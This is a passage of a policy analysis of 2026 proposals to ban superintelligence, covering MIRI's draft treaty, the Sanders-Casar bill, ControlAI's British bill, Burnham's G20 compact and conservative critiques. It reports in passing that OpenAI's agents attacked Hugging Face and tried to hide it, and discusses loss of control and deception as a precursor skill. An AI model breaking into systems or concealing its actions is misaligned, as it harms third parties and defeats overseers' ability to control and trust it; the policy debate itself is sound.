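The draft also restricts research that could help someone defeat the inspections, and some machine learning research, because better algorithms would gradually undermine limits on compute. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions to be as narrow as possible and compare them to existing ones on nuclear and chemical weapons. American experience with nuclear secrets is not very encouraging. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.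 A new training method could be even harder to control, since it can spread as a few pages of text, while building a bomb also requires rare materials.

Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to follow if Washington and Beijing agree. The coalition could offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose economic sanctions on states that refused to join. If that failed, they believe the coalition would be strong enough to suppress AI development elsewhere. This is plausible for a small country with a few data centres, but forcible suppression of a nuclear power such as Russia would carry the same risk of escalation as mutual sabotage.

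Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors, hurt investors, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but said the political will did not exist. Models have improved much in the year since, so a safe threshold might now be lower.

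### What the Sanders and Casar bill would do

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and a similar admission from Meta, and notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done.

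The two lawmakers narrowed their definition before introducing the bill three weeks later. The first summary's "match or exceed" wording would have included AGI. The definition in the release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". It keeps the separate test for systems that could disempower humanity and still does not specify which humans AI has to exceed.

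The bill would ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, with no expiry date. It would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Casar also told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If regulators read "deceive" literally, this second ban would apply to AI that already exists, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to hide what they were doing.

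The moratorium is separate and temporary. The Standard reports that it generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the government would adjust every year. R1 and gpt-oss-120B exceed the limit in MIRI's draft but fall below this threshold. Developers could not train or modify a covered system, or release one that was not yet public, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Cabinet departments take a long time to set up, and a president who disliked the moratorium could end it only by building this one. The Senate has to confirm the department's leaders, so senators opposed to AI could prolong the moratorium by blocking nominees.

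After the moratorium, companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

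Finally, the bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements, and the government would also use export controls and coordinate with allies. Congress can order officials to pursue a treaty, but the president conducts the negotiations, and a reluctant president could do very little.

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was among the original House sponsors. After the midterms she called for Democrats to put a moratorium and a ban at the top of their agenda "on day 1". Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both bills were still in committee at that point. They will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will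 have to introduce them again.

### Which provisions came from outside groups

The clearest link to an outside group is in an earlier bill, Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium* of March 2026. It quotes the October 2025 statement among its reasons for halting the construction of AI data centres. It also quotes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called on developers to pause training their largest models for six months. Sanders was therefore familiar with the institute's arguments well before he proposed a ban on superintelligence. But his ban is permanent, while the one in the statement could be lifted.

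There is no similar evidence that MIRI's draft influenced the bill, and Sanders and Casar do not mention it in their announcements. Both texts combine a compute threshold with an international ban, but their thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The European Union's AI Act already uses the bill's figure to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The draft treaty is behind the bill only in the sense that it sets out in detail the kind of agreement the bill tells the government to seek.

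Sanders and Casar cite the AI companies' own promises to justify the moratorium. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold the companies to these promises, although the promises left the companies to decide when to stop.

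### The case for prohibition

Governments usually regulate dangerous industries instead of banning them. A regulator can license a nuclear power station because engineers know what makes one safe. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align a very advanced AI system, so regulators would have no safe design to require. They accept that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but they think superintelligence is an exception. Humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI tools, they argue, but might never recover from losing control to an AI system.

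They also argue that governments take strict measures against risks far smaller than the roughly 10 per cent chance of human extinction that many experts attribute to advances in AI. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are matters of opinion, but Amodei himself has given a range of 10 to 25 per cent for a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

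A ban that binds everyone would also remove the competition that keeps any one company from stopping alone. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. Some AI company employees want a ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said in support of the bill that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

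### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Opponents object that a legislature cannot ban something it cannot define. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. His reply appears in Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition supporting the bill.

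He is right about regulation in general, but this bill's penalties include prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. A prosecutor would have trouble proving that a developer recklessly built something better than humans in "most domains" when the bill's summary describes the comparison so loosely.

The compute threshold avoids that difficulty, since a company knows roughly how many operations it has used. But the number of operations is only a proxy for danger. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over two years, and the moratorium would no longer cover it. The annual adjustment could keep up for a while. MIRI's restrictions on research target the algorithmic improvements themselves, but they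 would limit academic freedom much more.

### Whether China would comply

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory moratorium at home without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues support that objection with their estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, a developer elsewhere would catch up in only a couple of years unless the two countries enforced the agreement worldwide.

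Sanders answers by pointing to the Cold War, when Ronald Reagan, whom he calls an "arch-conservative", negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. He thinks the United States and China could do the same. Reagan's treaty did show that enemies can accept inspectors at their military sites. But Reagan and Gorbachev already agreed on what a nuclear weapon would do, whereas neither Trump nor Xi Jinping has said that superintelligence would escape its owner's control.

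A purely national ban on superintelligence does little lasting good by itself. If superintelligence is controllable, a country that bans it alone may hand great power to a rival. If it is uncontrollable, the rival gains nothing by building it, and the disaster still reaches the country with the ban a few months later. The ban's value is in what it might make possible, such as a more credible American offer to China, but this depends on the treaty provision, the part of the bill Congress is least able to enforce.

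### Surveillance

MIRI's limit of 16 chips would not affect ordinary laptops and phones, but it would apply to many universities, hospitals and small companies that have nothing to do with superintelligence. Inspectors would have to see enough of their work to know that they were not secretly training AI, and governments could misuse that access against competitors or critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the present course is more dangerous, because whoever controls very powerful AI could use it for mass surveillance and policing.

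That defence is stronger for controls on chips than for a ban on research. An inspector can count servers without reading anybody's papers, but enforcing a research ban requires knowing what scientists are working on. The intrusion would also grow over time, because hardware equal to 16 H100s will become cheaper and more common as computers improve, and a halt that lasted decades would have to cover more and more of it. The bill would be less intrusive at first, since few companies can afford 10²⁵ operations, but it is also easier to evade for the same reason.

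### The benefits a ban would forgo

Supporters say people can have most of what they want from AI without superintelligence. Casar spoke of medical breakthroughs and stressed that his bill would not stop all AI systems. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants powerful tools for science and medicine instead of machines designed to replace people. But the moratorium's threshold is based on the number of computing operations, regardless of a model's purpose, so it could also cover a very large model built only to design drugs.

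About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose superintelligence did what its enthusiasts hope and prevented all of these deaths from the day it arrived. On a rough calculation that counts only people alive today, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. If the risk started at 10 per cent, even a ban that removed it completely would be worthwhile only if it lasted no more than about 13 years.

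The assumption is very generous to superintelligence, since new treatments would still need trials and factories. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, the same ban would be worth keeping for more than a century. Anyone who counts future generations, or who shares MIRI's view that the risk is much higher than 10 per cent, would also accept a far longer delay. But a delay is justified only if it reduces the danger, and the draft agreement restricts some of the research that might reduce it.

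### Responses from Republicans and other Democrats

The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The day before Sanders introduced it, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence", and repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Given his new name for AI, he may have used "superintelligence" to mean only the industry as a whole. Either way, he is very unlikely to sign a ban.

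Some Republicans had already proposed controls that stop short of a ban. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a bill that Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The Department of Energy would test the most powerful AI systems and fine developers at least $1 million a day if they did not take part. Officials would also help Congress assess the risks of superintelligence, according to Congress Docket. The bill would give the government evidence before it decided what to forbid. A draft from Rep. Obernolte focuses on rules for frontier developers and would write the government's existing testing center into law.

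Bannon is the ban's best-known ally on the right. He signed the October 2025 statement, joined Sanders in opposing data centres, and appeared at the same AI conference as Sanders in September 2026. But he holds no office, and populists outside Congress have not yet won Republican votes for a ban.

Democrats outside the progressive wing mostly responded with their own plans. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a proposal to regulate AI the day before the bill appeared. The week before, Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Both governors are possible presidential candidates in 2028, and neither proposed a ban. In Congress, moderates such as Ted Lieu had backed the kill switch bill, which lets development continue.

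Even groups that worry about superintelligence were divided. The Alliance for Secure AI is a nonprofit that wants an enforceable deal with China. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives were looking beyond Congress to the next presidential election. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said.

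## ControlAI's ban bill in the British Parliament

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons that would ban superintelligence, two weeks before Bernie Sanders introduced his in the US Senate. The campaign group ControlAI drafted Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill after spending more than a year persuading British politicians that the danger was real.

### How ControlAI recruits politicians

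Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, used to work at the AI safety company Conjecture, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Connor Leahy directs ControlAI's American operation. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), which he posted under his first name, Miotti argues that governments will not take on the burden of stopping superintelligence unless the people in them are convinced of the danger, and that almost nobody was telling lawmakers about it. His plan is to persuade lawmakers first, then win national bans, and finally build a coalition of countries that can enforce a ban with inspections and sanctions.

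The group started in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff wrote to politicians they had never met, briefed them one at a time on the risk of extinction and asked them to sign a statement. They then encouraged the signers to speak out publicly and act in Parliament. By May 2026 the statement had 125 signers, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. About half of the politicians who heard a briefing and did not already support the campaign signed. Only about three employees worked on this full time.

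lgonza and a co-author rate this as one of the fastest campaigns of its kind. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate bill, took more than five years to win over 246 parliamentarians. The two authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, as they acknowledge, and the comparison flatters the campaign. Zero Hour wants support for a particular bill, whereas ControlAI's statement calls superintelligence a threat to security and asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which Labour had already promised in its 2024 manifesto. It does not mention a ban.

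Some supporters want something different. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, is leading the campaign, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). She told Ahmed that success would mean heavy investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails. A British company that took the investment and tried to catch up with American companies could easily break the law ControlAI has drafted.

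The campaign reached far fewer ministers than backbenchers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. That may partly explain why the bill had no supporters in the government, though it had some in every large party.

### Defining superintelligence by what it could overpower

The test in Sobel's bill is whether a system could seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting round the authorities. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from May 2026, lists these authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The draft may differ in places from the version Sobel introduced.

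One advantage of the definition is that security officials already judge threats to the state, whereas there is no agreed way to measure general intelligence. But whether a system can overpower the police depends partly on how well the police are defended. A model that could shut down police communications might fail after engineers repaired the flaw it relied on, and its legal status would then change even though nobody had altered the model. The definition also does not require the system to act on its own, so it might cover a powerful hacking tool operated by a foreign spy.

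A regulator would also have to apply the law before any such system existed. In a Lords debate on 29 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a speaker praised a comparison with the Warnock committee on fertility treatment. In the 1980s that committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos, long before anyone could keep an embryo alive that long. This is a good precedent for legislating early, but the embryo limit is easier to enforce because an inspector can check an embryo's age in a laboratory's records, and there is no similar record of how close a model is to overpowering the army.

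ControlAI's draft avoids this problem by making it a crime to move towards superintelligence as well as to build it. The Home Secretary would have to list four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use that skill with little human direction. An improvement in a skill is "material" if an expert would call it a meaningful increase.

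Suppose a London company trains a model to find security flaws so that its customers can repair them, and the share of test systems that the model can break into unaided rises from 20 to 35 per cent. An expert would probably call this a meaningful improvement. If the company intended it, the company would have committed the bill's main offence, and its defensive purpose would not excuse it. If the improvement was a side effect, the court would presume that there was a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company ignored this risk or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. Proof that the company broke the government's safety rules would normally be enough.

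The regulator would therefore rarely have to decide whether anything was superintelligent. It would need good tests of four skills, and the AI Security Institute already tests models for hacking ability. The drawback is that the offence is broad. AI abilities tend to improve together, so most new frontier models would probably show a material improvement. Pinsent Masons quotes Sobel telling MPs that AI promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity". But on a strict reading, his bill would stop most work in Britain on general-purpose frontier models, including models well short of superintelligence.

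### Powers over precursors

The draft treats skills as one of three kinds of precursor.

| Precursor | What it covers | What the draft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, and anything else the Home Secretary adds | Make large suppliers keep records of their customers and report to the government |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulation, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Make developers take precautions against improving them |
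| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Ban it |

Cloud companies and other large suppliers of compute would record who used it, how much they used and, as far as the supplier knew, what for. Every supplier, large or small, would have to report customers it suspected of breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering. Unlike MIRI's treaty and the American bill, the draft sets no limit on compute, so it would not become outdated as algorithms improved. But a customer could lie about the purpose of a training run, and the supplier's records would show only the run's size.

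The precautions on skills would include filtering training data and making sure that training does not reward behaviour such as successful manipulation. Before setting these rules, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament what dangers they address, how each rule reduces those dangers and why the rules restrict no more than necessary. The explanation would have to be reviewed at least every six months.

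The ban on automated research depends on who directs the work. A researcher could let a model write the code for an experiment she had designed, but she could go to prison for life if she built a system of agents that chose their own experiments and ran them without a person approving each main stage. Building superintelligence would carry the same maximum sentence. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have the models and equipment destroyed.

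Google DeepMind would probably be affected more than any other company. The offences would cover its London researchers even if they used American data centres, as long as a substantial part of the work took place in Britain. The offences would not cover work done wholly abroad, so the company could move the researchers to California. Britain would then lose some of its best AI scientists without delaying superintelligence.

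The bans would also bind the Crown, so the intelligence agencies could not build an AI system that was better at hacking, even to use against a country that was building one itself. A government that expects AI-assisted attacks on its infrastructure is unlikely to accept that.

Inspectors could enter business premises and test any AI system there. In an emergency, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop using a system for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no law. Sobel had earlier proposed a different regulator, the AI Security Institute, in the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*. The institute has the technical staff that the Home Office would need to find. The draft would let the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to a public body. It also contains errors that a parliamentary committee would have to correct.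 For instance, the penalty for failing to take precautions refers to the wrong subsection.

### The duty to seek a worldwide ban

The draft would oblige the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement that bans superintelligence and restricts its precursors. Britain would have to hold a meeting of ministers from different countries at least every six months, and the Home Secretary would report to Parliament annually on the negotiations. A court could check whether the meetings had taken place, but could hardly check whether the minister had tried to persuade anyone. The Home Secretary is also an odd choice for this job, since the Foreign Office normally handles treaties.

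Sobel concedes in a PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, that the bill alone may not produce an agreement. He quotes Geoffrey Irving, until recently the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, argues that every government should be able to support a prohibition, because none gains from a technology that nobody can control.

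In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a minister under three Labour prime ministers, says he thinks Britain has the right experience to help negotiate a superintelligence treaty because it helped negotiate treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, land mines and the arms trade. The chemical weapons treaty is a more encouraging precedent than the land mine ban, because the United States, Russia and China all joined the first and none of them joined the second. The land mine ban still saves lives in the countries that signed it, but a superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries where nearly all the leading developers work.

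### From the Ten Minute Rule to the second reading

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. It is a private member's bill, meaning its sponsor is not a minister, and few of these become law. He told MPs that superintelligence would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

The government turned the bill down the same day. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did not think the bill was the "right approach", although ministers were exploring narrower action on risks to national security. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, also on 8 September, brought the bill far more attention than a backbencher's speech usually gets. The next day, Burnham told the Commons that AI posed risks to national security but "could be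 the source of solutions", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek an international agreement. They came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 were former ministers and that another signatory, Robin Butler, had run the civil service. This was serious support for a bill three days old, but the signatories were only about one in 20 members of the two Houses, and fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed ControlAI's milder statement by May. Some of the 93 may have missed the letter, though others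 probably wanted regulation rather than a ban. The government did not change its position.

ControlAI's supporters had also tried a smaller measure. In March Sobel had proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Shortly before Sobel introduced his ban bill, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea in the Lords, calling it a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort.

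The government rejected this too. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not prevent people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. That is a good reason not to rely on a kill switch, but one might still be useful if a dangerous system were running in a British data centre. Peers could still vote for the amendment, but the Commons could then remove it.

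Darren Jones, a Labour MP and former minister under Keir Starmer, wrote an open letter to Burnham and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. He asked for the United Nations to intervene in "the unsafe development of super intelligence". According to another legal briefing on Mondaq, he thought governments had to act whether or not AI companies' warnings were genuine. His letter is easier for sceptics to support because it accepts that the companies may be exaggerating the danger to promote their products. He did not call in the letter for Parliament to pass Sobel's bill. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights separately called for a new AI law.

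The Commons listed the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for Friday 13 November. No debate or vote that day appears to have been reported. That would be normal, since MPs give most of the time on these Fridays to bills that won a ballot at the start of the session. When time runs out, clerks read the titles of the remaining bills, and a single MP can block any of them by calling "object". The government has another chance to bring in its own AI law in the next King's Speech, which sets out its plans for a session, but lawyers do not expect one before late 2027.

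### Burnham's Manchester compact

Burnham said in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 year and seek a single set of global standards, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. On 30 November he gave a committee of senior MPs a much more urgent reason for doing so. The AI Security Institute had written to him that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", because companies were using AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute also said it was highly uncertain whether AI would outrun human control.

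Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" at their summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives its four principles:

1. People stay in control of AI systems and can step in when something goes wrong.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
3. Independent experts assess how well companies manage the risks.
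4. The public benefits from AI, including in science and medicine.

The AI Security Institute is to propose technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The table compares these plans with ControlAI's draft.

| | ControlAI's draft bill | Burnham's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Building superintelligence | A crime in Britain | No ban |
| Automated AI research | A crime unless people approve each main stage | Human control "at every level" of development |
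| Outside scrutiny | Compulsory inspections | Independent assessment, with no British law to require it |
| Incidents | Leniency for developers who report their own | Developers should report them |
| Emergency shutdown | Orders lasting up to six months | Rejected in September |
| International goal | A worldwide ban | A compact on safety principles |

Diplomacy is where Burnham has moved closest to the bill. Sobel and the signers of the September letter wanted AI safety on the G20 agenda, and it is now the main item. Burnham's first principle is human control "at every level" of AI development (Associated Press, 2026). If the G20 came to read those words literally, companies could not let AI systems choose and run their own research, which is close to what the bill would forbid.

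The rest of the compact covers how companies develop AI and would let them continue towards superintelligence. The institute's letter makes that hard to justify. An independent expert can confirm that a company carried out its safety tests, but the confirmation is worth much less if nobody knows whether the tests would catch a dangerous system. Ministers could reasonably answer that the institute was uncertain and that a ban based on uncertain evidence would have serious drawbacks. They would then need to say what evidence would change their minds, and the four principles don't include this.

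Both the United States and China belong to the G20, which is an advantage. But the G20 makes decisions by consensus and cannot enforce them, and Trump has already rejected global control of AI. He could refuse to sign an agreement, or sign only after other leaders had removed anything that might slow American companies. The date is also a problem, because Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until November 2027, and in some forecasts, companies will have fully automated AI research by then.

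### Miotti's argument against pacing

Days after the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He thinks a superintelligence that nobody can control would be just as deadly if it arrived a few years later. A limit on the pace of development would not, by itself, require anyone to show that a superintelligence is safe.

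Dario Amodei, though not replying to Miotti, has argued that pacing could greatly reduce the risk by giving researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment. Suppose that superintelligence is three years away at the present speed and researchers need five years to learn how to control it. Development at half speed would give them six years, which is enough. If they need 30 years, pacing fails and only a long ban would work. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, so Miotti goes too far when he says that pacing would do nothing, and Amodei's estimate of a year or two is no better supported.

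Supporters of pacing can also argue that their policy would be easier to get adopted. Miotti expects governments to move quickly once they understand the danger, and cites the letter to Burnham, which appeared three days after Coxon's warning. But ControlAI had been recruiting parliamentarians for 21 months by then, so the letter shows how quickly it could call on existing supporters, and is weak evidence of how quickly a government would change its mind.

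On China, Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries rather than a global regulator. Its members would ban superintelligence at home and use bilateral agreements, "credible deterrence" and Western control over advanced chips to stop anyone else from building it. Deterrence would carry the same risk of escalation that critics found in MAIM. Control over chips is safer, but it would need Taiwanese and Dutch cooperation, and Miotti expects compute to become harder to track.

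## The dispute among conservative and free-market institutes

Conservatives were among the British parliamentarians who asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence. In the United States, think tanks and magazines on the right disagreed about the question after Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development. Writers at free-market institutes opposed both a slowdown and a ban. Other conservatives thought people who want to preserve a society should be wary of a technology that could overturn it.

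### Waiting for evidence of harm

Mani Basharzad is a research associate at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. In an August video described in a Townhall column, he complained that governments want to regulate the effects AI could have instead of the effects it is having. He was answering "We Must Act Now", an open letter whose signers included economists with views as different as Paul Krugman's and Tyler Cowen's. They feared that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. In reply, he quoted the Stanford economist John Cochrane: "You see AI everywhere, except in productivity and labor statistics." For now, Basharzad said, "We should do nothing about AI." The columnist adds that governments could write targeted rules once they have data on real problems.

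Cochrane's remark adapts one that the economist Robert Solow made about computers in 1987. American productivity growth picked up less than ten years later, so a technology can be missing from the statistics shortly before it has a large effect. Some caution about forecasts is still sensible, because people have often been wrong about what machines would do to jobs.

Waiting also works better for frequent harms than for rare, irreversible ones. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day and gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000, there will be 100 cases a day, and a regulator would soon know what to fix. But if there were a 1 per cent chance each year that a developer would permanently lose control of a system, there would still be a 95 per cent chance of five years passing without a disaster. Five quiet years would therefore be very weak evidence of safety.

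OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so by August Basharzad also had an actual incident to consider. By his own standard, the attack seems to justify at least a rule on how companies contain their models during testing.

Until such rules exist, this position relies on existing law to deal with harm, and existing law is poorly suited to that attack. The main American statute on computer crime punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but lawsuits give companies a reason to be careful only up to the amount of damages they could afford to pay.

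### Leaving it to the companies

Bronwyn Howell, a New Zealand academic and a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, argues in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026) that the leaders of AI companies should find solutions themselves instead of passing the job to politicians. The companies could take many precautions without a new law, such as testing models on machines with no internet connection. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, which is why more than 1,000 employees had asked the government for help in July. Howell's advice therefore works best for precautions that put a company at little disadvantage to its competitors.

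James Pethokoukis, her colleague at the institute, was more interested in why people wanted a ban. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), he traces calls for a permanent ban to people across the political spectrum who dislike the risk and disruption of a market economy driven by technology. The abundance movement in his title wants governments to make it easier to build things like housing and power plants. On his Substack, he also compares alarm about AI to alarm about climate change, and thinks much the same interests are behind both. Alex Epstein, who defends fossil fuels, makes a similar comparison in PJ Media's *Free AI* (2026), accusing opponents of AI of ignoring its benefits and exaggerating its hazards.

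An aversion to disruption may explain some of the support for a ban, but it doesn't explain well the warnings from Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Amodei, who chose careers building the technology. It also doesn't settle whether the warnings are right. Pethokoukis considers carbon pollution a real problem, regardless of his view of the people who campaign about it.

In *FP! Week In Review #41*, an issue of his newsletter, Faster, Please!, that also dismisses the economics of AI 2040, James Pethokoukis writes that AGI and superintelligence could arrive "sooner rather than later". In July, in a passage that appears in Instapundit's *JAMES PETHOKOUKIS*, he wanted "safeguards, not suppression", with targeted rules for AI in government systems, for sensitive data and for what the big American platforms distribute. His forecast causes some difficulty for this fairly relaxed policy, because he offered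 it to readers who think very advanced AI is not on the horizon, and he does not seem to be one of them.

His distrust of regulators is easier to defend. He objected that the government's informal security reviews can delay a new model with little public explanation. A rich company can survive the delay, but a start-up that releases its models openly may not. *Welcome to the Machine* (Crews 2026), a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, goes much further and calls schemes to control AI "progressive tools to control society". Crews begins with OpenAI's own call for new institutions to manage superintelligence, and sees the resulting entanglement of government and industry as the real danger.

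Adam Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation*, criticized a different proposal, Bernie Sanders' idea that the government should own half of the industry. He told PJ Media that government has a poor record of creating new technologies and that nobody would want the Post Office to run the internet. The internet is an awkward example because it grew out of a network that the Defense Department funded. His objection also does not apply to safety rules, since an inspector can check a reactor without being able to design one.

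These arguments date back to at least 2023. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month AI pause that year, the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* accepted that AI could have far-reaching effects on security and society, but argued that a pause would bring significant costs and risks of its own.

### Whether slowing down means losing to China

Thierer also warned that the Chinese "are there waiting", and that their systems would have censorship and surveillance built in. Pethokoukis made a similar point in the title of a September commentary, *Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad*.

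The argument assumes that China would keep going at much the same speed if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* finds this assumption doubtful. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. It compares the Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader.

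How much of its lead America would keep depends on the policy. If American companies kept building new models at the same pace but released them six months later, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or on automated AI research would use up part of the lead, though ChinaTalk thinks probably not all of it. Under a permanent ban, Chinese companies could eventually overtake American ones, so the fear of losing to China is a stronger argument against prohibition than against pacing.

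Even the American Enterprise Institute was divided. Its paper *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), published within days of Pethokoukis's commentary, argues that a slowdown is possible if the United States makes a serious effort to get China to hold back too.

### The innovator's burden of proof

Brad Littlejohn is a program director at American Compass, a conservative think tank. In an essay for the magazine Persona in early December, he described hearing a senior government adviser, whom he does not name, explain his philosophy of AI. The adviser wanted to let the technology spread first and then pass laws against particular harms as they appeared, such as chatbots that encourage suicide. The adviser called this the conservative way because it meant experimenting, learning and adapting.

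Littlejohn thought the man was treating society as software. AI companies release a model, see what goes wrong and correct it in the next version, which they call iterative deployment. Littlejohn argued that this is fine for an ordinary app, but that releasing a product that could change how people work, learn and form relationships is an experiment on all of society. If it harmed a generation of children, he argued, an update could not undo the harm.

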